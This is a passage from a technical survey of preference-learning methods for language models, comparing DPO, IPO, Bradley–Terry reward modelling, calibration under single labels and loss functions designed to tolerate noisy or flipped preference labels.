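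In their run with a separate reward model, the reward and the win rate rose together over the range they tested. But when both policies were still close to the reference policy, DPO had the higher win rate. Stopping DPO early enough may therefore be better than switching to a separate reward model, although one comparison on one dataset isn't enough to establish that.

Jiang, Huang and Wei found that models trained on HH with either DPO or IPO got worse at commonsense reasoning and mathematics. IPO's target margin is finite, which rules out an unbounded margin as the cause of its decline. Drift outside the labeled pairs could explain the decline under both methods, since both constrain only the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. The content of HH could also explain it.

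### When DPO and reward-based training part ways

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only under a condition on the reference policy. Let $\delta$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let $\Delta r$ be the true difference in reward. The optimal policy in two-stage training has

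$$\delta^* = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

If the reference policy favors the rejected response by 20 nats and the preference probability is 0.8, then $\delta^* = -20 + 13.9 = -6.1$. The optimal policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability, because the KL penalty for a larger change would outweigh the gain in reward. Yang and colleagues say that equivalence fails in such cases because DPO keeps increasing $\delta$.

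They checked the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and it failed for 45.5% of the pairs at $\beta = 0.1$. The standard deviation of $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ was 46.69 nats, while the reward correction $\Delta r/\beta$ averaged only 0.20. The 46 nats needed for a preference probability of 0.99 in the worked pair are therefore about one standard deviation of the log-probability gaps before any preference training.

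The 45.5% failure rate is harder to interpret. An average correction of 0.20 nats means a reward difference of 0.02, for which the Bradley–Terry model predicts a preference probability of 0.505. Either these labels were almost coin flips or, more likely, the reward scores were not on the Bradley–Terry scale. Because the correction is so small, the failure rate is close to the share of pairs in which the reference policy already favored the rejected response.

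It is often harmless for a policy to give a chosen text a lower probability than the rejected one. Longer texts generally have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the probability by a factor below 1. A page on freezing and drying basil would normally be much less probable than two sentences about a glass of water, even for a model that writes a long answer most of the time.

The condition also doesn't explain why the two methods differ. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that DPO's algebra holds whatever the sign of $\delta^*$, and that the gap arises because DPO's optimum is infinite. One-sided labels make that optimum infinite. If eight of ten labels favored the chosen response in the example, DPO's optimum would also be $-6.1$. If all ten did, DPO would diverge even when the reference policy already favored the chosen response. This agrees with the proof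 by Azar and colleagues that the two optima coincide whenever a finite one exists.

In a run of realistic length, the same pairs can cause the opposite problem. For a pair with $\delta_{\text{ref}} = -46.7$, the DPO margin is 4.67 by the time the policy gives both responses equal probability, and the gradient weight has dropped below 0.01, so training may stall before the policy reaches that point. When Yang and colleagues worsened the reference policy by training it on rejected responses, DPO reached length-adjusted win rates of 15–17% on AlpacaEval 2, while their variant with an extra margin reached 24–28%. That variant pushes the log-ratios further than DPO does, so large log-ratios aren't always harmful.

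The two methods can also differ when the labels reflect the true probabilities. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) considers policies that aren't flexible enough to represent the true reward. DPO then finds the closest reward the policy can represent, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often in the data. The resulting policy can reverse some preferences or earn a lower average reward than the model it started from, which the paper says can't happen in two-stage training.

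Another explanation is that rewards may be easier to learn than policies. *DDO-RM* (2026) describes a theoretical result of this kind, with the caveat that it relies on stylized examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that the better method depends on the flexibility of the models, the amount of data and how wrong the assumptions are. An underfitted reward model is one of several possible reasons for an advantage, and nobody has shown that it is the main one.

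### Too weak even for uncertain preferences

Even if margins were finite, the KL penalty would not be enough to prevent overoptimization, in which a policy keeps improving according to the learned reward while its true quality falls. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem under the assumptions that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that true rewards lie between 0 and some maximum $R_{\max}$, so no preference is deterministic.

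The optimal KL-penalized policy can still raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. With $R_{\max} = 1$, no preference probability exceeds 0.73, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the factor can reach $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. Errors in the learned reward are also exponentiated. If the reward model overrates a type of response that is rare in the data by 0.5, then at the same $\beta$ the probability of those responses rises by an extra factor of about 150 relative to correctly rated responses.

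Raising $\beta$ reduces the effect of these errors but also suppresses real improvements. Huang and colleagues construct an example in which every value of $\beta$ leaves DPO either vulnerable to overoptimization or too cautious. They also prove that adding a term that favors keeping the reference policy's responses likely doesn't solve the problem in general. They instead add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than the KL divergence as the policy moves away from the reference policy. This penalty limits the factor to roughly $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$, or 11 in the same example.

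Even for this method, the data needed for Huang and colleagues' guarantee grows exponentially with $R_{\max}$, which they consider intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. When a preference is nearly certain, labels provide little information about the size of the reward gap. A hundred labels on a pair with a preference probability of 0.99 would contain one dissenting label on average, and about 37% of such samples would contain none.

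## Whether single labels can still teach probabilities

A reward model uses one set of weights for all pairs, so labels on similar pairs can together determine a probability that no single label could. The divergence argument leaves this out because it assumes each pair is fitted separately.

### A hundred pairs with one label each

Suppose 100 prompts like the basil question each have a short answer and a long one. A different rater labels each pair, and 80 of the raters choose the short answer. If the model has a separate margin for every pair, the best fit sends 80 margins to plus infinity and 20 to minus infinity. If the model's only input is which answer is short and which is long, it gives all 100 pairs the same margin. The average loss is then the same as for one pair with 100 labels split 80 to 20, so the best margin is 1.39. This gives the correct probability of 0.8, even though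 each pair has only one label.

The separate margins fit the recorded labels better than the shared margin but predict new labels worse. On the recorded labels, their loss can approach zero, while the shared margin's can't go below 0.50. Suppose training stops when every separate margin reaches 4.6 in the direction of its label, and new raters then judge the same pairs. If the preference probability is 0.8 on every pair, the new labels match the recorded ones 68% of the time, so the separate margins' average loss on the new labels is $0.68 \times 0.01 + 0.32 \times 4.61 \approx 1.48$. The shared margin's loss is still 0.50, and guessing 0.5 for every pair would give 0.69.

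Ordinary probabilistic classification relies on the same fact. A weather forecaster sees each day only once, as either rainy or dry, but can still learn that it rains on 30% of days with a certain pressure pattern.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts the use of the Bradley-Terry model in reward modeling with its use in chatbot leaderboards. One leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, enough to estimate a separate score for each. Preference datasets typically have only half as many comparisons as responses, because each response appears in one pair. Reward modeling is therefore a regression that predicts rewards from features of the text. Sun and colleagues prove that if the reward is a smooth enough function of these features, a neural network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones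 as the number of comparisons grows.

The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks very slowly as data is added when there are many features. With 100 features and a combined smoothness parameter of 4, halving the bound takes about 67 million times as much data, ignoring logarithmic factors. Real text may vary along far fewer relevant dimensions, so the proof shows that pooling can work but not how much data it needs.

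Sun and colleagues also derive the Bradley–Terry model from raters who always give the same label to the same pair. Each rater adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the response with the higher total, so all the randomness comes from which rater is asked. Single labels from such raters can teach the population's probabilities if raters are assigned to pairs at random. If one crowdworker labeled all 100 basil-like pairs, the model would learn that worker's taste. This is a practical concern for HH because a small group of workers produced much of the data.

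### The calibration of models trained on HH

Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on HH were not overconfident, so single hard labels don't inevitably push fitted probabilities towards 0 and 1. To get enough test pairs for the measurement, they held out 35% of the data from the first two phases of collection, about 49,000 comparisons. They grouped the test pairs by the difference $\Delta$ between the two responses' scores and calculated how often the crowdworker had chosen the higher-scoring response in each group. For a calibrated model this share is $\sigma(\Delta)$, or 73% at a difference of 1 and 88% at a difference of 2.

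Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident: workers chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than the models predicted. If score margins had grown without limit, the models would have been over-confident. Underfitting may explain the under-confidence, since the mixture is hard to learn. A model trained mainly on one of the two tasks did much worse than chance on the other.

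Bai and colleagues typically trained for one epoch, which probably helped. The model then updates on each label only once, so training approximately minimizes the expected loss on fresh labels, which is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities. One epoch doesn't guarantee that the model learns these probabilities, however, since Zephyr fit its training labels perfectly after a single epoch.

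The calibration also applies only to the kind of data that Bai and colleagues tested. They had dropped the weakest preferences, so the model predicts how likely a worker with a clear preference is to choose a given response. On some comparisons written by people, the same kind of model gave a high probability to the wrong response. In the worst case, it scored a fluent explanation of how US presidential elections work, which contained subtle errors, much higher than a response that admitted not knowing.

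### Repeated passes and isolated pairs

Training on the same labels again undoes the benefit of pooling, because the model starts to memorize individual pairs. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) trained reward models for three epochs. The training loss dropped sharply after each epoch, when the pairs repeated, but loss and accuracy on held-out pairs were best after the first. Accuracy peaked at 65% on PRISM and 72% on a second dataset and fell only slightly with further training, so a model can become much more overconfident with little change in accuracy.

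Developers of large models have had the same problem. Meta trained its reward models for one epoch because longer training could lead to overfitting, according to *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of open models. *Command A* (2025), a report from Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse" in performance when reward models were trained for a second epoch. Cohere trained on soft labels, so they may not be enough to prevent memorization.

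Pooling can't help a pair that has nothing in common with the others. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, so the fitted margin is close to its true value of 1. They compare the first with the third only once, and the third has a 0.27 probability of winning. If it wins, its fitted margin over the first goes to infinity, and a policy that maximizes the fitted reward chooses a response whose true reward is 0 instead of 1.

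A larger dataset doesn't solve this if the rare comparison becomes proportionally rarer. Suppose that each of $n$ comparisons has a $1/n$ chance of involving the third response. For large $n$, there is about a 37% chance that exactly one does, and if so, a 27% chance that it comes out the wrong way. The fit therefore fails about 10% of the time however large $n$ is. Zhu and colleagues give each response its own reward, whereas a neural network would share information between similar responses. In real reward models, the same failure could be a risk for prompts or answers with few similar examples in the data.

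### Ignorance can look like disagreement

Pooling also produces intermediate probabilities when the scorer always gives the same pair the same label. Suppose a fixed scorer, such as the recorded GPT-4 ratings in UltraFeedback, labels the 100 basil-like pairs. It prefers the short answer unless that answer contains a factual error, and 20 of the short answers do. A reward model that can't detect the errors learns a probability of 0.8 that the short answer is preferred in every pair. The model is perfectly calibrated over the 100 pairs, but the scorer's probability of preferring the short answer is 1 on 80 pairs and 0 on the other 20.

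Here the reward model predicts 0.8 because it cannot detect the errors. A better model would detect them, and its probabilities would move towards 0 and 1. If the 0.8 came from raters who disagreed about every pair, a better model would still predict 0.8.

Checking calibration against single labels can't show whether predictions are right for each pair or only on average, because the check averages over all pairs with the same prediction. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecast that predicts a 30% chance of rain in two different weather patterns. If it rains on 20% of days in one pattern and 40% in the other, and both are equally common, the forecast is right on average but wrong for each pattern. Halpern and colleagues compare predictions with the share of raters who preferred each response, which can reveal such errors but requires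 several labels per pair.

Thies and colleagues also measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench2, where a model picks the best of four responses. They converted the four scores into probabilities and compared these with how often the predictions were right. Better-calibrated models were generally more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect and was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Each prompt in the benchmark has a fixed answer, so a model that always picked it with full confidence would count as perfectly calibrated. The results therefore show how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, but provide no evidence about human disagreement.

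The individual annotations in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 allow a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotation as a separate row. They then measured the probability each model gave to the response it scored higher, on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. This probability was about as high on pairs where the raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed, even for models trained on every annotation.

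Training on every annotation made the models less decisive. On MultiPref pairs where no rater opposed the majority's choice, the average probability fell from 0.79 to 0.67. This is probably too low for such pairs, and suggests that the models couldn't distinguish pairs the raters agreed on from pairs that divided them, and so averaged over both. Models can do that and still be calibrated overall, so the result doesn't contradict the HH findings, but it means that good average calibration is not enough to identify contested pairs.

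The form of the model was part of the problem, because the texts did contain some information about which pairs would be contested. Models that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict a distribution of rewards for each response were better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones. Their AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random divided pair as more contested than a random agreed one, was 0.16 higher.

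### When no rewards fit the probabilities

Pooling also depends on the Bradley–Terry model being a reasonable description of the preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask what fitting the model recovers when it is false. Let $\omega(y \succ y')$ be the share of comparisons between $y$ and $y'$ that $y$ wins in the distribution that generates the data. Leaving out the prompt, they prove that the expected loss is

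$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(y \succ y')\,\|\,\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big)\Big],$$

where $C$ and $Z$ don't depend on the rewards and the average weights each pair by how often it is compared. The divergence is between the true and fitted win probabilities. If some set of rewards produces the true win rates, fitting recovers those rates on the compared pairs. Otherwise it finds a compromise that favors the pairs compared most often.

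For example, suppose that 80% of raters prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer A to C. These preferences have a consistent order, but no rewards produce them. The margins of 1.39 for A over B and B over C add up to 2.77, which would give A a 94% chance of beating C. The best Bradley–Terry fit depends on how often each pair appears in the data:

| Comparison | True probability | Fit with equal numbers of comparisons | Fit with ten times as many A–C comparisons |
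|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| B over C | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| A over C | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The fitted probability of A over B falls by five points because the developer changed what to compare, although nobody's preferences changed.

Pukdee and colleagues found the same kind of lasting error in a simulation. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model held and 6.6 when it did not. The fitted rewards approached the same target in both cases, so more data would not eliminate the difference between the two errors.

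If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the model is guaranteed to fit the data exactly. In a small part of HH, someone wrote the chosen response by editing the rejected one, so the two aren't independent. The model may still fit such data, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Margin and connectivity

Even when suitable rewards exist, they are easier to learn from some datasets than from others. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the difference to margin, the gap between two responses' rewards, and connectivity. A larger true margin makes two responses easier to rank correctly, because a moderate error in the fitted margin won't reverse their order. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs distinguish between reward functions that would behave differently on the test data. Suppose raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare a response from one pair with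 a response from the other. For a model with a separate reward for each response, connectivity is zero, and the labels can't show whether A is better than C. They can only do so if the responses share features that the model uses.

To test this on real data, they trained a simple reward model, a linear function of a frozen language model's features, on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested all four versions on UltraFeedback pairs that another reward model had relabeled.

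| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety comparisons) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (a further preference dataset) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity had the lowest accuracy, and UltraFeedback, which had a large margin and fairly high connectivity, had the highest. But the comparison covers only four datasets, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test prompts. PKU-SafeRLHF also slightly outperformed HH, although its margin was similar and its connectivity was much lower.

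If the margins are on the Bradley–Terry scale, a margin of 9 corresponds to a probability of 0.9999, but the models were right only 74–82% of the time. The models would then be extremely overconfident, as one might expect from fitting thousands of weights to 10,000 hard labels. This theory explains high accuracy at ranking responses, which doesn't require accurate probabilities.

### The same restriction in DPO

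DPO also predicts preferences from differences between scores, so it can't represent every set of preference probabilities either. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, an October 2026 paper, measure the misfit by adding up the log-odds around a triangle of responses. For any set of rewards,

$$[r(A)-r(B)] + [r(B)-r(C)] + [r(C)-r(A)] = 0.$$

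In the example with 80% on every pair, the sum is $1.39 + 1.39 - 1.39 = 1.39$. The triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over random triples, and it is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

Wills and colleagues prove that DPO's best achievable loss exceeds the minimum by at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl, plus a term that a larger network can make as small as desired. They also prove that if the true and fitted probabilities stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1, the excess loss is at least a constant multiple of the triangle-curl, so a larger network cannot remove it.

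The error can still be small. If each pair in the example is compared equally often, the best fit ranks all three pairs correctly, and its loss is only 0.017 above the minimum of 0.50. The error is much larger when the preferences form a cycle. If 80% of raters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the best fit would give every pair a probability of 0.5, and its loss would be 0.19 above the minimum.

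These theorems exclude unanimous preferences, whose log-odds are infinite, but allow a single label per comparison. The guarantee for finite datasets applies only to rewards clipped to a fixed range, which rules out infinite margins.

### One scaling law for deterministic and noisy labels

Label noise may have little effect on how quickly performance improves with more data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (September 2026) proved that the same scaling law holds for deterministic and noisy preferences.

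In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $s$, and a fraction $p$ of the responses suit any given prompt. A policy chooses a response after seeing $M$ comparisons, and its KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed $K$. A deterministic label always favors the response with the higher reward, while a noisy label is one draw from the Bradley–Terry model. In both cases, the average gain in reward over the reference policy is at most

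$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The data impose a limit because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The best of $N$ normal draws is only about $s\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, so even perfect labels can't provide a larger gain. The KL budget imposes a similar limit, roughly that of choosing the best of $e^K$ responses.

To show that a policy can achieve this rate of growth, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair once. If the labels are deterministic, these comparisons give the complete ranking. When labels are noisy, the researchers rank each response by its share of wins, which pools the single labels from its many pairs. For $M = 300{,}000$, each response is in 773 comparisons, so its share of wins has a standard error below two percentage points. The expected loss from choosing the wrong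 winner tends to zero as the dataset grows.

Their experiments are closer to real preference data because each response appears in only one pair. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled 300 pairs for each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on the labels for one pass. For the noisy version, they drew each label once and kept it fixed, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the deterministic ones. Two independent draws of these labels would agree on 55% to 66% of pairs, so the labels were about as noisy as the human data from HH and *Safe RLHF*, or noisier.

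They then used each small model to select the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and measured the gain with the large model. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain with deterministic labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. A curve based on $\log M$ did about as well, at 99.0% and 95.4%. These results support slow growth under both kinds of label but don't settle the exact formula. The percentages describe only the shape of the curve, so noise could lower the gain at every dataset size without changing them.

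Both versions assume that every response has one true reward, so a label that favors the worse response is an error. Pooling labels can average out such errors. If raters disagree because they want different things, more labels would give a better estimate of how many prefer each response, but wouldn't produce a ranking they all share.

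## Objectives that limit the effect of hard labels

A developer with only one verdict per pair has no preference probability to train on, but can still change the loss. Some losses stop changing the policy once it has moved a set distance, and others give less weight to verdicts that look wrong.

One pair is enough to compare them. Let

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

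be the change in the log-ratio of the chosen response to the rejected one, in nats. The DPO margin is $m = \beta h$, and with one hard label the DPO loss, $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$, keeps falling as $h$ grows. In the worked numbers below, the coefficient is always 0.1.

### A finite target

To derive IPO, Azar and colleagues change what the policy maximizes. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO in effect reward a response with the log-odds of winning, which are infinite for a response that always wins. IPO rewards the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1:

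$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\big[p^*(y\succ y')\big] - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that the compared responses come from, and $\tau$ does the job of $\beta$. The best policy reweights the reference policy by $\exp(p^*(y\succ\mu)/\tau)$, where $p^*(y\succ\mu)$ is the average chance that $y$ beats a response from $\mu$. For any two responses it therefore satisfies

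$$h = \frac{p^*(y\succ\mu) - p^*(y'\succ\mu)}{\tau}.$$

Nobody observes the quantities on the right. Azar and colleagues prove that a squared loss on $h$ has the same minimum if the label $I$ replaces their difference, with $I = 1$ if the rater preferred $y$ and 0 otherwise. Each row then counts twice, once with the chosen response first and once with the rejected response first, which gives

$$\tfrac12\big[(h - \tfrac1\tau)^2 + h^2\big] = \big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

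The target is $1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 nats when $\tau = 0.1$, or a relative shift of 2.5% per token over 200 tokens. The loss rises again beyond this target.

IPO doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model or that any label is wrong. If eight of ten labels favor A, eight rows have a target of 5 for $h$ and two have a target of −5, so the best value is the mean, 3. With a single label for A, IPO overshoots this by 2 nats, while DPO would overshoot without limit. However, the proof requires both responses to be independent draws from $\mu$. Pairing the best response in a batch with another from the same batch doesn't meet this condition, so the target is still finite but no longer follows exactly from the objective.

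Azar and colleagues also tried IPO on the three-response problem (A over B, B over C, A over C) in which DPO put all the probability on A. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when the coefficient $\tau$ was large. IPO's targets for the three pairs can't all be met at once, so the exact solution has a log-probability gap of $1/(3\tau)$ between A and B and between B and C. A gets 96% of the probability at $\tau = 0.1$, but only 45% at $\tau = 1$, with 32% for B and 23% for C.

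Another of their experiments, with four responses, is less convincing. The fourth response beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at $\tau = 0.1$ IPO favors the fourth response and DPO the first, because log-odds give the 99% result too much weight. But if raters compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate, and the fourth response has the highest. DPO should then favor it too, unless raters compared the first two responses with each other far more often than they compared the other pairs.

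### Assuming that some labels are flipped

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that each pair has a correct verdict and that the recorded one is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the same for every pair. It trains on a mixture of the recorded label and its opposite:

$$\ell_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

The minimum is at $\sigma(m) = 1-\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this gives a margin of 2.2, or 22 nats. For $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it gives 13.9 nats, which is the correct change for a preference probability of 0.8. The stopping point is therefore correct only for pairs whose true preference probability is $1-\varepsilon$.

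The mixture biases the loss even when $\varepsilon$ is correct, as Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out. They subtract the loss on the opposite label instead of adding it:

$$\ell_{\text{corr}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If chance reverses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels, the average of this loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. On a single hard label, though, the correction makes divergence worse. Since $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the formula simplifies to

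$$\ell_{\text{corr}} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m,$$

which has no lower bound. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the loss is about −1.25 at a margin of 10 and −12.5 at a margin of 100. DPO's gradient weight fades to zero as the margin grows, but the corrected loss has a weight that is always 0.125 higher, so the push never stops.

Only opposing labels can stop the margin from growing without limit. If a share $q$ of many labels for the pair favor A, the best margin satisfies $\sigma(m) = (q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which has a solution only when $q$ lies between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. When each pair has one label, opposing labels must come from similar pairs, which affect the margin through the model's shared weights. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the policy's scores and parameters stay within fixed bounds, which rules out divergence in their theory. Under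 their assumptions, flips multiply the data needed for a given guarantee by about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 1.6 at a 10% flip rate and 25 at 40%.

### Discounting labels that the model disputes

DPO pushes hardest on pairs where the model most strongly disagrees with the label, which is risky if the label is wrong. To reduce that push, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, add a bounded term:

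$$\ell_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\big[\ell(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

The added term is the probability that the model assigns to the opposite of the recorded label. With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 14$, the gradient weight falls to 0.25 when the model assigns the recorded label a probability near 0, compared with nearly 1 under DPO. When the model assigns both labels equal probability, the weight is about 1, compared with 0.5 under DPO.

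Both terms fall as the margin grows, so a single hard label has no finite target here either. Like Chowdhury and colleagues, Liang and colleagues assume that labels flip at random, at the same rate for every pair. They prove that a flip rate below one half doesn't move the minimum of the added term. At that minimum, however, the model gives probability 1 to whichever response most raters prefer, so the method resists noise by treating an 80% preference as certain. The logistic term partly offsets this. If eight of ten labels favor A, the full loss has its minimum at a margin of 38 nats, while the correct margin is 13.9.

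ROPO also changes the data. After each round, it discards the 20% of pairs with the largest losses. It then generates new responses to the prompts from those pairs and adds pairs in which an original response beats a new one.

In Maximum Preference Optimization (MPO), Jiang and colleagues use almost the same bounded term, without the reference policy, and regularize with separate data. For one recorded label the loss is

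$$\ell_{\text{MPO}} = -\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big].$$

$\mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}}$ holds the examples that trained the reference policy, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}$ is pretraining text. The preference term treats labels as draws from $p^*$ and, as in ROPO, is optimized when the majority's choice gets all the probability. Any limit on the effect of hard labels comes from the last two terms, which penalize the policy for making ordinary text unlikely. They also guard against both responses losing probability, which IPO's target doesn't prevent.

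The gradient of the bounded term is close to zero when one response is already much more probable than the other, which often happens when the responses differ in length. Jiang and colleagues therefore start training with a logistic loss and switch to the bounded term later.

| Loss | What it assumes about a label | Best $h$, one label | Best $h$, eight of ten labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | A draw from the Bradley–Terry model | no limit | 13.9 nats |
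| IPO | A draw from any preference probability | 5 nats | 3 nats |
| Conservative DPO, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Wrong 10% of the time | 22 nats | 10.5 nats |
| Noise-corrected DPO, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Wrong 10% of the time | no limit | 19.5 nats |
| ROPO loss, $\alpha = 14$ | Wrong at an unknown rate below 50% | no limit | 38 nats |
| MPO preference term | A draw from any preference probability | no limit | no limit |

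### Uncertain labels and wrong labels

Suppose a rater picks the long answer to the basil question. IPO treats this label as a possibly accurate report of the rater's preference and limits how far any such label can move the policy. The noise-corrected loss treats some of these labels as mistakes and corrects for them, which makes sense if the rater misclicked. But if the rater is one of the 10% who always prefer the long answer, the correction removes a real preference, and the policy moves 19.5 nats towards the short answer instead of 13.9.

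The noise rates in this literature don't distinguish the two cases. Liang and colleagues cite rates of 20% to 40% in preference data. If every pair had a correct label and raters made independent errors, two raters would agree 68% of the time at a 20% error rate and 52% of the time at a 40% error rate. The 63% agreement on HH would imply an error rate of about 25%, so counting ordinary disagreement as error is enough to produce noise rates of the size these papers describe.

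### Results on real preference data

Comparing these losses at the same coefficient is misleading, because a coefficient of 0.1 sets a target of 5 nats for IPO, 22 nats for conservative DPO and no target for DPO. *The Paradox of Preference* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2024) is a good example. They trained a Zephyr model further on about 5,200 Chatbot Arena conversations labelled by both people and GPT-4-Turbo, then scored it on MT-Bench.

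| | GPT-4-Turbo labels | Human labels | Human labels, tuned coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 6.75 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| DPO | 6.99 | 6.72 | 7.18 |
| IPO | 5.13 | 5.48 | 7.11 |

At the default coefficient of 0.1, IPO made the model much worse, which a limit of 5 nats shouldn't do. The software may have averaged IPO's log-probabilities over tokens, as some implementations do, which would make the target 5 nats *per token*. The training losses fit this explanation. DPO's final loss on the GPT-4-Turbo labels implies a log-ratio of around 40 nats, yet IPO still missed its target by nearly 2.

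Tuning almost closed the gap between the methods. The best DPO coefficient was 0.00625, far below the default. The listed losses suggest that the best IPO coefficient was about 0.5, which cuts the target to a fifth. With both methods tuned, the experiment gives no reason to prefer IPO, but it doesn't show that IPO is harmful.

The comparison between human and AI labels is also inconclusive. With DPO at the default coefficient, the model trained on GPT-4-Turbo labels scored higher on MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 as the judge. A panel of three people also preferred that model's answers, by 63 to 46 with 51 ties, but this difference could be due to chance. Devanathan and colleagues tuned the coefficient only for the human labels, which raised the score by more than the difference between the two label sources.

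On HH, Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much each method raised a Llama 2 model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses. The improvement was 46% for DPO, 39% for conservative DPO and 51% for the noise-corrected loss, with the last two assuming a flip rate of 10%. The corrected loss pushes the policy harder than DPO does on every recorded label, and conservative DPO pushes it less, so this ordering could reflect how far each policy moved as much as how well each loss handled label errors.

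MPO's results mostly concern forgetting. After training on HH, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 67.1%, compared with 58.9% for DPO and 58.5% for IPO. Accuracy before preference training was 64.8%. But the separate data used to regularize MPO was the same data that had taught the model mathematics, so continued training on it explains the result without reference to how the loss treats labels. When Jiang and colleagues left out the separate data, MPO and DPO had the same average accuracy, 62.0%, over a wider set of benchmarks.

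### Inferring which labels are unreliable

A single flip rate treats a careful rater and a careless one alike. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a reliability $\eta$ for each rater, the probability that the rater's label matches a hidden correct one. During training, the method uses the current margin to compute the probability that each recorded label is correct,

$$w = \frac{\eta\,\sigma(m)}{\eta\,\sigma(m) + (1-\eta)\,\sigma(-m)},$$

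and trains on $w$ as if it were a soft label. It then moves each rater's reliability towards the average $w$ of that rater's labels. This is an expectation–maximization algorithm, which alternates between guessing hidden values and refitting the model to the guesses.

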